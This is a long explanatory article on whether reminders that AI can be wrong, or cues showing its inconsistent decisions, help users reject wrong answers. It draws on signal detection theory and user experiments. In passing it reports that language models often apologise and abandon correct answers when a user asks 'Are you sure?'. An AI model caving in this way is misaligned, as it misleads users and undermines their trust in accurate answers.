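# Reminding users that AI can be wrong, and showing them its inconsistent decisions: what keeps users appropriately sceptical

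## The two interventions and how their success is measured

Designers who want users to think harder about whether to accept each answer from an AI system mostly either remind them that the system has limits or show them where it contradicts itself. Researchers in human–computer interaction and psychology have tested both interventions, usually by counting how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without the intervention. It is fairly easy to make people accept fewer answers, but harder to make them doubt specifically the wrong ones.

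In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and had most of them consult a chatbot, running on one of three 2024 models, before choosing a course of action. Two participants typed very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain that can cause a sudden, violent headache. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

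Suppose our patient is the one with the dark room. Under the answer stands a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, a notice now standard in such products. The line is true, but it was just as true for the other patient, whose answer was right. Now suppose the screen also shows the other patient's exchange. The two pieces of advice cannot both be right for the same symptoms, so the patient has a reason to doubt this answer in particular, though still no way of knowing which of the two to follow. (Bean and colleagues tested neither intervention. The pair comes from their transcripts.)

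### The forms each intervention takes

The mildest reminder is a standing disclaimer, a notice that is always on screen. Other reminders appear before the task begins, within each answer, or at fixed intervals during a long session. A reminder may contain only a general warning that the AI can be wrong, or it may give a figure, such as the AI's accuracy on past cases. A figure helps because users rarely work out an AI's reliability on their own.

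An inconsistency cue is a display that shows the AI treating similar cases differently or contradicting itself. It might show a loan officer two past applicants with nearly the same income and debts, one approved and one refused. It might also show several answers to one question. Generative models can produce different outputs from identical input, so asking again is an easy way to find disagreement. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) calls this property generative variability. A contradiction can also occur within a single exchange. In one of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

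Inconsistency is only a rough sign of error. Two applicants can differ in a way that justifies different decisions. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, also points out that language models often apologise and abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" A contradiction obtained that way may make users doubt the right answer. An AI can also make the same mistake every time, which leaves no contradiction to show.

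### What counts as success

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust because people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. To apply these definitions, researchers need a ground truth, an answer known to be correct, to compare with the AI's output.

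These measures also count errors whether or not the user was at fault. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI on one of its rare mistakes, that is overreliance by the definition above, even though deferring was plainly the sensible policy.

Discrimination, or how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones, is more useful for judging reminders and cues than how many outputs the user accepts overall. In this field, a lack of discrimination typically appears as blanket scepticism, where the user accepts fewer outputs whether they are right or wrong.

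A fall in trust ratings is weak evidence that users have become appropriately sceptical. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a disclaimer even made one respondent more confident in the information, because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

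Counting acceptances is better, since it records what people do, but the total doesn't show whether they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to entrance-exam problems that were too hard for them to check. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw arguments for and against each one. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers, so the total alone would have shown no effect. But the group that saw the arguments accepted more of the right answers (67.7% against 60.9%) and fewer of the wrong ones (about 47% against about 53%, working back from the accuracy figures). These numbers are rough, since each group had only 25 people.

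A rise in appropriate reliance can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their share of appropriate decisions.

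### One hundred answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that a reminder lowers both rates by 10 points. The last column below shows a hypothetical ideal inconsistency cue, which lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 60% and leaves acceptance of right ones unchanged.

| | No intervention | Reminder | Ideal cue |
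|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 88 | 78 | 84 |
| Appropriate decisions | 76 | 70 | 80 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

With the reminder, the user rejects 2 more wrong answers and 8 more right ones. The reminder would seem the stronger intervention if success were measured by overall acceptance, because it reduces the number of accepted answers by 10, while the cue reduces it by only 4.

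The reminder is still worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is very likely true for the patient with the headache, because a missed haemorrhage is far worse than four needless trips to hospital, but probably not for someone polishing an email. The threshold depends on the AI's accuracy. When both acceptance rates fall by the same amount, the break-even ratio is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%, so the more accurate the AI, the more harmful a wrong acceptance must be, relative to a wrong rejection, to justify a general reminder. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for separating a faint signal from noise, to derive the same dependence. It shows that how suspicious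 a checker should be depends on the odds that a statement is true and on how good or bad each outcome would be.

The harm from rejecting a right answer depends on what the user does next. A user who looks the matter up loses a few minutes, while one who acts on a worse idea loses the benefit of the right answer. Similarly, rejecting the 2 extra wrong answers is a gain only if the user ends up with something better.

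Signal detection theory also supplies the bottom row of the table. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, and c measures the general leaning: negative values mean a tendency to accept, positive values a tendency to reject. In the example the reminder moves c from −1.06 to −0.68, which is the intended push towards caution. But d′ drops as well. If the user's discrimination had held steady while acceptance of right answers fell to 80%, acceptance of wrong ones would have fallen to about 66%, not 70%. An equal drop in both rates is therefore slightly worse than neutral on this measure.

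Real users don't always lean towards accepting. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, all from studies of pre-2025 AI systems, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct judgement in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.43, almost the same as the imaginary user's, and a c of about +0.63. These people discriminated just as poorly, but they rejected too much advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time, and a reminder that AI can be wrong would have pushed them further towards rejecting.

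Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same separation in terms of payoffs. They compare the participant with an ideal decision-maker who, in each case, picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff, the person's own or the AI's. They then calculate what this decision-maker would score if forced to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the participant did. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's scores with and without this constraint is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the constrained score and the participant's actual score is the loss from poor discrimination, which a reminder cannot reduce if it changes only how often people accept the AI's answer.

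### How experimenters set up the test

The simplest design shows participants the advice together with the task, much as a chatbot user would see it. But when a participant gives the same answer as the AI, researchers can't tell whether they followed the advice or already thought so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when the person's initial decision already matches the advice.

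Most researchers therefore have participants answer first, then see the advice, then revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design and 4 showed the advice with the task (the categories overlap). The basic measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which participants changed to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes how to split it by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which participants switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The 34% and 80% from Berger and colleagues are figures of this kind.

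The design has a price. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and few chatbot users write down their own view before asking. I would expect, for that reason, that

 experiments of this type understate overreliance in everyday use.

Think-aloud studies have fewer participants but collect more detail. Participants say what they are thinking as they work, so the experimenter hears whether they noticed a disclaimer or a contradiction and what they made of it. Written reasons can provide some of the same information. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident", and another seems to have held back information to test the chatbot.

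AIs in laboratory experiments usually make far more errors than finished products do. Palod and colleagues made half their answers wrong on purpose, because with a nearly perfect AI even a user who accepts everything scores well. Because the break-even ratio depends strongly on accuracy, a reminder that is worthwhile in such an experiment may not be worthwhile in use. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the measures are also hard to apply to chatbots, because an answer can be partly right and its influence can build up over many turns, with no single moment of acceptance to count. They suggest also tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and whether users open the sources.

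### Automation bias and the design guidelines

Much of the concern about overreliance goes back to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. Aviation researchers described it first. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

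Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce users' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, so the numbers don't transfer directly to clinics, but expertise gave only partial protection in this experiment.

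Industry design guidance recommends reminders among other measures. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sets product teams three goals: give users a realistic picture of what the system can do, signal when they should verify an answer, and make verifying easy. Disclaimers and first-run messages serve the first goal. For the second, the framework proposes having the system express uncertainty and adding friction, meaning steps that make the user decide, wait or check before accepting an answer. It also warns that many of these measures can backfire and recommends testing them with users.

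Weisz and colleagues at IBM also recommend explaining limitations, making uncertainty visible and using friction at key decision points. They advise designers to draw attention to differences between outputs from the same prompt, which is close to an inconsistency cue, but they list this advice under managing variety, as a way to help users compare several outputs, rather than under trust and reliance. To evaluate the principles, 18 design practitioners judged an earlier version for clarity and relevance against nine commercial products, and two product teams then applied them. This was a reasonable test of whether designers can use the advice, but it did not measure whether users accept fewer wrong answers.

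## What theory predicts: general reminders and case-specific cues

The design guidelines recommend both reminders and displays of disagreement, but they don't explain why either should lead users to reject wrong answers in particular. Signal detection theory, the source of d′ and c, suggests that a reminder mostly changes how readily people accept any answer, right or wrong, while a display that varies from case to case can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. How much the display helps depends on what kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

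### A threshold for accepting answers

Psychologists developed the theory for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was present. Because hearing is noisy, silence and a faint tone can sound alike, so listeners have to decide how tone-like something must sound before they answer yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this reasoning to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues built on their work to analyse how people take advice.

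A user who reads an AI's answer forms an impression of how sound it is, perhaps from how well it fits with what they already know. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. In this model, d′ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

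The imaginary user accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If the average wrong answer is at 0, the average right answer is at 0.44 and the user's threshold is at −0.84, so most answers of both kinds are above it. To accept only 4 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 16 through caution alone, the user would have to raise the threshold to +0.84, and would then accept only about 28 of the 80 right answers, down from 72.

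With the threshold in the best place, a user accepts an answer when

[p / (1 − p)] × L > k,

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, L is how many times likelier the impression is with a right answer than with a wrong one, and k is the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. With p at 80% and equal harms, the imaginary user should accept practically everything, because such weak impressions almost never outweigh odds of four to one. If accepting a wrong answer does four times the harm, the best threshold is the midpoint, where the user accepts 59% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones.

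A reminder may lower the user's estimate of p or make them think harder about k, but either change applies equally to every answer. The reminder doesn't change L, the only term that differs between answers, because the same message appears beside right and wrong ones. It therefore shifts the threshold without changing how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even the threshold may move less than it should. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews decades of experiments, from visual inspection to military target detection, in which people did not adjust their thresholds enough to suit the odds and payoffs. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". A test of accuracy also might not reveal a shift in threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants whose AI recommended a conclusion needed less evidence to reach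 it than participants whose AI worked from hypotheses, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Whether more caution makes people more accurate depends on what they fall back on. In the model that Berger and colleagues use for yes/no questions, a person who rejects the AI's advice keeps their own answer, and human and AI errors are independent. It follows from their formula that if a reminder lowers the acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount δ wherever person and AI disagree, accuracy changes by

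δ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy).

In their dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a 10-point drop in acceptance would have lowered accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points. When the task was judging whether book reviews were positive, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, so the same drop would have raised accuracy by 0.4 points. On this model, a reminder that only makes people more cautious improves their accuracy only if they are better at the task than the AI.

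### When a reminder makes users check

The argument has one large exception. A reminder may lead the user to check an answer, which brings in new information about it. If the imaginary user checked a random quarter of all answers, always found out whether they were right, and treated the rest as before, acceptance of right answers would rise to 92.5% and acceptance of wrong ones would fall to 60%. This would raise d′ from 0.44 to 1.19, slightly better than the ideal cue in the earlier table.

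Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate four steps a user must complete to catch an AI's error and act on it. The user must become sceptical, try to verify the answer, find the error, and let the result change the decision. They note that most studies measure only the last step and infer the others. Finding the error can be the hard part. One participant in an experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, reported checking medical answers carefully through web search and felt very confident, yet got half of them wrong.

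A reminder can also name the kind of answer that the AI tends to get wrong, such as drug doses or citations. If users recognise those answers, they can judge them riskier than others, which can improve overall discrimination between right and wrong answers even without checking. The reminder still doesn't help them tell a right dose from a wrong one.

### What a contradiction reveals

An inconsistency cue gives information about a particular pair of answers. To see how much, let an AI decide two cases that have the same right yes/no answer, and let it make errors independently with probability e. The two decisions differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

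e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

The user knows that one decision is wrong but not which, so each has a 50% risk of error. The decisions agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both wrong, with probability e². The risk of error given agreement is therefore

e² / [e² + (1 − e)²].

If e is 10%, the decisions differ in 18% of pairs. Each answer's risk of error is 10% before the comparison. Afterwards, it is 50% where the decisions differ and 1.2% where they agree. A user who rejected every contradicted answer and accepted all the others would accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56.

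The 50% doesn't depend on e. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, contradictions appear in about 2% of pairs, but each still means that one of the two answers is wrong. As the AI improves, contradictions become rarer but stay just as informative, while a general reminder becomes harder to justify.

The user may also have some idea which of the two answers is wrong. If the user's impressions of a right and a wrong answer vary independently, the right one will seem more plausible with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. For the imaginary user that is about 62%, a little better than chance. Agreement is stronger evidence on open questions than on yes/no questions, because an open question has many possible wrong answers and two independent errors will rarely match.

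The assumption that errors are independent is weak here, because an AI that has learned a false rule will apply it to both cases, and the two wrong decisions will agree. Suppose that half of all errors are systematic in this way. The AI then gets both cases wrong together with a probability of 5%, and otherwise makes independent errors at a rate of about 5.3%, which keeps the total error rate at 10%. The middle column below shows the result.

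| Total error rate 10% | No errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 18% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Risk of error where they disagree | 50% | 50% | – |
| Risk of error where they agree | 1.2% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Errors that cause a contradiction | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Risk of error if the AI got the other case wrong | 10% | 53% | 100% |

Contradictions are as alarming as before when they appear, but more than half of the errors now cause none. If all errors are shared, no pair disagrees and the user never sees a cue, although the AI is still wrong 10% of the time. Language models do make such errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, describes how measures based on consistency miss confident hallucinations, where a model repeats the same false claim every time it answers. These measures show the least uncertainty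 in such cases, although the user most needs a warning then.

The bottom row is for a different display, which shows the AI's decision on a similar case alongside the ground truth. If errors are independent, a past mistake on the other case doesn't change the risk of error on this one. If half are shared, it raises that risk from 10% to 53%. A display of past cases is therefore most useful where contradictions fail as a cue, provided the ground truth is known. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested such a display in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and participants took wrongly decided examples as a sign that the AI's current prediction was unreliable.

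### Which cases count as similar

So far the two cases have had the same right answer by assumption. In practice somebody has to decide that they are similar enough. Fairness researchers face the same problem with individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues expressed the principle as

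D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, and D is how differently the system M treats them. Nearly everything depends on the choice of d, and the formula leaves that choice open.

Of the two similar loan applicants, the one who was refused may have missed several repayments, which the display leaves out. Or the lender may require an income of at least three times the repayments, and one applicant has 3.01 times and the other 2.99. The lender has then applied its rule correctly to both, though a critic could still object to a rule that treats them so differently. (The formula compares probabilities of approval, which would have to be close for two such applicants, so a fixed cut-off can't satisfy it.) But if an AI's decisions vary at random between applicants who deserve the same treatment, the variation is unfair even where nobody can establish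 which decision was right.

Poor matching quickly weakens the cue. With the same 10% rate of independent errors, if the right answers differ in one pair out of ten and the user doesn't know which pairs these are, the risk of error falls from 50% to 34% where the decisions differ and doubles to 2.4% where they agree. If the right answers differ in half of the pairs, the risk is 10% either way, so the cue is useless.

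Designers can choose which features make two cases similar, let users choose them, or have software measure similarity. Software that relies on the same features as the AI will probably overlook the same differences. Asking a chatbot the same question twice removes the need to judge similarity, but the second answer comes from the same model, so it is more likely to repeat the first answer's mistake. A more distant comparison, such as putting the same question to another model or using a case with different surface details, may expose more errors but also give more false alarms.

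### When checking is worth the effort

With both interventions, the user still has to decide whether to check the AI's output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics to this decision. People weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort, and they are likely to overrely on the AI when the benefits don't justify the effort. On this account, an AI's explanation won't reduce overreliance if working through it takes as much effort as doing the task without it.

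In its simplest form, checking pays when

r × s × h > m,

where r is the risk that the answer is wrong, s the chance that a check finds the error, h the harm avoided and m the cost of the check. Say that a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, a check takes 3 minutes and a check always succeeds. Checking then pays whenever the risk exceeds 15%. A user who knows that the AI is wrong 10% of the time will sensibly check nothing, and a truthful reminder gives them no reason to change. If the reminder makes them overestimate the risk at, say, 20%, they should by the same reasoning check everything, which takes 300 minutes per 100 answers and saves 200.

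If the errors are independent, the contradiction cue raises the risk of error to 50% for 18 of the 100 answers and lowers it to 1.2% for the others. The user spends 54 minutes checking those 18 and finds 9 of the 10 errors, which saves 180 minutes. If half the errors are shared, the user makes 9 or 10 checks and finds only 4 or 5 errors, but each check is still worthwhile. Checking an answer takes just as long with the cue, but the user finds one error in every two checks on average, rather than one in every ten.

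People seem to want this kind of direction. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence indicators, and one said that an indicator could help determine "how much research I should put in myself". Designers can also make answers easier to verify. Blanchard and colleagues argue that source citations do this and so reduce reliance on wrong answers, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

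### Repetition

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated message, should affect reminders more than cues. Someone who asks an AI with a 10% error rate 20 questions a day sees a notice on every answer about 600 times a month, 540 of them beside a right answer. A cue that appears only on contradictions comes up 108 times, 54 of them beside a wrong answer. Users see the cue less often and often find an error when they check, so they have less reason to ignore it. In the threshold model, a user who stops noticing a reminder gradually returns to the old threshold and stops the extra checking it prompted. Field studies of security warnings and medical alerts have found that people respond less to repeated messages.

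This prediction is about rates and depends on the quality of the cue. If cases are matched so poorly that most contradictions have an innocent explanation, users may learn to dismiss the cue as well.

### Answers without a warning

A cue that marks some answers also changes how users see the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers may infer that somebody has verified the headlines without labels.

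In their Bayesian model, the inference can be reasonable. If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers label half of the false ones, then 50 true and 25 false headlines out of every 100 remain unlabelled. An unlabelled headline then has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. Readers who reason correctly will still believe the 25 unlabelled false headlines more than before.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated headlines, and one group saw a notice on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the perceived accuracy of false headlines without it rose slightly to 0.229. The second experiment put a large "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines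 they would consider sharing. Willingness to share fell from 29.8% to 16.1% for stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without a stamp. Across all false headlines it still fell, to about 21%, so the warnings helped overall. When the researchers also stamped most true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly, because it was now clear that unstamped headlines hadn't been checked.

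Inconsistency cues justify some extra confidence in unflagged answers, because agreement between two decisions lowers the risk of error, but users may infer too much. In the example with shared errors, the risk of error when two decisions agree is 5.8%, but a user who assumes the errors are independent will put it at 1.2%. *SpanUQ* warns that people who see a partly highlighted answer may reasonably assume that the rest has passed a check. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence as a sign that the AI had already verified the answer and that she didn't need to.

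Experiments with AI outputs offer only indirect evidence so far. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises one in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images. This resembles the implied truth effect, but the labels showed how an image was made, not whether the claim was false.

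Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and showed some participants the AI's uncertainty. When the display highlighted uncertain words, participants agreed with the AI more often (73.0% against 67.4% without any display). Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones, and these two effects did not differ significantly. In the threshold model, d′ rose from about 0.90 to 1.02 and c fell from about −0.49 to −0.70, so participants mainly became more willing to accept answers. A display that showed uncertainty for each step of the reasoning left agreement unchanged but reduced checking: participants opened links for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7% and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Both results fit the idea that people treat the absence of a warning as reassurance,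 but they don't establish it, because the experiment didn't compare errors in highlighted text with errors in unhighlighted text.

A standing disclaimer avoids this problem because it applies to every answer. The remedy that worked with headlines is only partly available for inconsistency cues. An interface can show whether it has compared an answer with others, but a "compared and consistent" mark can't replace a "TRUE" stamp, because answers that share an error would get the same mark.

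## Experiments on warning users that the AI can be wrong

A warning that leads users to check an answer helps only if they can find the error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on a task where users could find the error by looking again. Other researchers have tried warnings on harder questions and on matters of opinion, which checking can't settle.

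### One warning before an easy task

Participants played clinicians screening patients for an invented disease. They saw pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and classified each sample by whichever colour was more common. After some practice, they judged 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation above each picture, then 25 more without it. The AI was wrong about all 10 samples with one particular 60/40 mix of colours and right about the other 50. The task came from the same researchers' *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), in which people working alone made errors on 0 to 6% of samples, depending on the mix.

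In Experiment 1, 175 students began by reading either that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", that 80% are correct, or nothing about accuracy. Experiments 2 and 3 recruited 198 and 243 people online and replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make erroneous recommendations. Experiment 3 also had a group that read the warning but never received any recommendations. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong. (The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.)

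| Experiment and message | First phase (60 samples) | Second phase, no AI (25 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The results of Experiment 1 fell in the expected order, but only one difference between groups was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute divided the critical samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without. In the second block, participants who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read no figure (p = .022). Between the first and second blocks, those who had read no figure had moved towards the AI's answers, while the errors of those who had read "20% wrong" stayed about the same.

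In Experiment 2, the general warning had a significant effect overall (p = .005). In Experiment 3, a preregistered replication, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants followed 32% of the wrong recommendations, and the 3-point gap between them and unwarned participants was not significant. Both groups did far worse than people who worked alone. Across Experiments 2 and 3, weighted by number of participants, people followed 24% of the wrong recommendations with the warning and 32% without it, so the best guess is a modest benefit.

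Vicente and Matute consider the warning more successful in the second phase of Experiment 3, when the AI was off. They conclude that it kept people from picking up the AI's bias, because unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI, whereas warned participants did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants, with error rates of 15% and 24%, was not significant. In all three experiments, the warning also had no detectable effect on how often participants followed the AI's bias when classifying new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

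In this task, the warnings hardly ever led participants to reject correct recommendations. In the first phase, every group with the AI correctly classified 98–99% of the samples that the AI had labelled correctly. We would expect this if warned participants were checking the labels, because a suspicious user who looks again at a correctly labelled picture sees that the label is correct.

Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate also suggest that the warning changed how carefully people looked at the samples more than what they believed about the AI's accuracy. In Experiment 1, the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. The group given no figure came closest, estimating 22.3%, compared with 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group, yet it followed the AI's errors most often. In Experiment 2, 93% of warned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6%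 of the others, a significant difference, but the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly.

A single message at the start produced all of these effects. Its effect did not fade significantly within the session. In Experiment 2, the gap between warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly across the three blocks, and in Experiment 1 it was significant only in the second block. However, the online sessions lasted about 14 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a tool that people use every day.

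### Stating the error rate or the accuracy

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users that an AI is "20% wrong" rather than the equivalent "80% correct", because stating the error rate draws attention to the mistakes. Psychologists have good reason to expect such a framing effect, since people rate a medical treatment as more effective when told it has a 50% success rate than when told it has a 50% failure rate.

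The experiment doesn't establish the effect for AI advice, though. In the block where "20% wrong" beat no information, it did not significantly beat "80% correct" (p = .997), and "80% correct" did not significantly beat no information. Vicente and Matute also describe an earlier study in which Kim and Song gave people an AI's suggestions for surviving in a desert. Stating either the AI's accuracy rate or its error rate lowered trust and acceptance compared with stating neither, and the two framings did not differ. An older experiment by Lacson and colleagues, in which people searched for a letter among other letters, did find a difference between the framings.

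The recommendation to state the error rate is a reasonable default, because designers lose nothing by following it and the trend in Experiment 1 supports it. It matters more that the warning is true. In an experiment by Gaba and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute also cite, people who read an explicit warning about bias became less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Disclaimers attached to the answer

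On harder questions, users can't tell whether they or the AI is right just by looking again. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 online participants two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans, where they had to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered, read advice generated with GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

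One group saw the plain advice, and three others saw it with an intervention:

- The reliance disclaimer was a fixed sentence at the end of the advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information".
- Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability, pink below about 61% and red below about 37%.
- The implicit answer gave the reasoning without the conclusion, so that participants had to work out which option the argument supported or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

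The next table covers the LSAT cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. It gives the share of these cases in which the participant switched to the advice, and the d′ calculated from those shares.

| LSAT questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reliance disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
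| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced overreliance. With highlighting, participants accepted 18 points less of the wrong advice, but also 14 points less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. Highlighting didn't significantly improve this ratio because of the drop in accepted right advice, although that drop was not itself significant. The implicit answer didn't significantly improve the ratio either (p = .09).

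The disclaimer was the only intervention under which participants accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong, and the only one that significantly improved the ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). Under the threshold model, this should happen only if the disclaimer made people check the advice. Perhaps they reread the argument, although they spent about as long on the advice as people without the disclaimer.

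The result may also have been due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested this ratio twelve times, for three interventions on the LSAT and at three definitions of reliance on the jars, and did not correct for the number of tests. One result at p = .04 among twelve is weak evidence. None of the interventions significantly changed how many questions people finally got right.

The jars tell a different story about the same disclaimer. Estimates can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues measured the weight of advice,

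(final estimate − first estimate) / (advised number − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Suppose we count a participant as relying on the advice if they moved more than halfway. The disclaimer then lowered reliance on helpful advice from 80% to 74% and on unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. Neither change was significant, and d′ stayed where it was, at 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it. This is the pattern that the threshold model predicts for a reminder.

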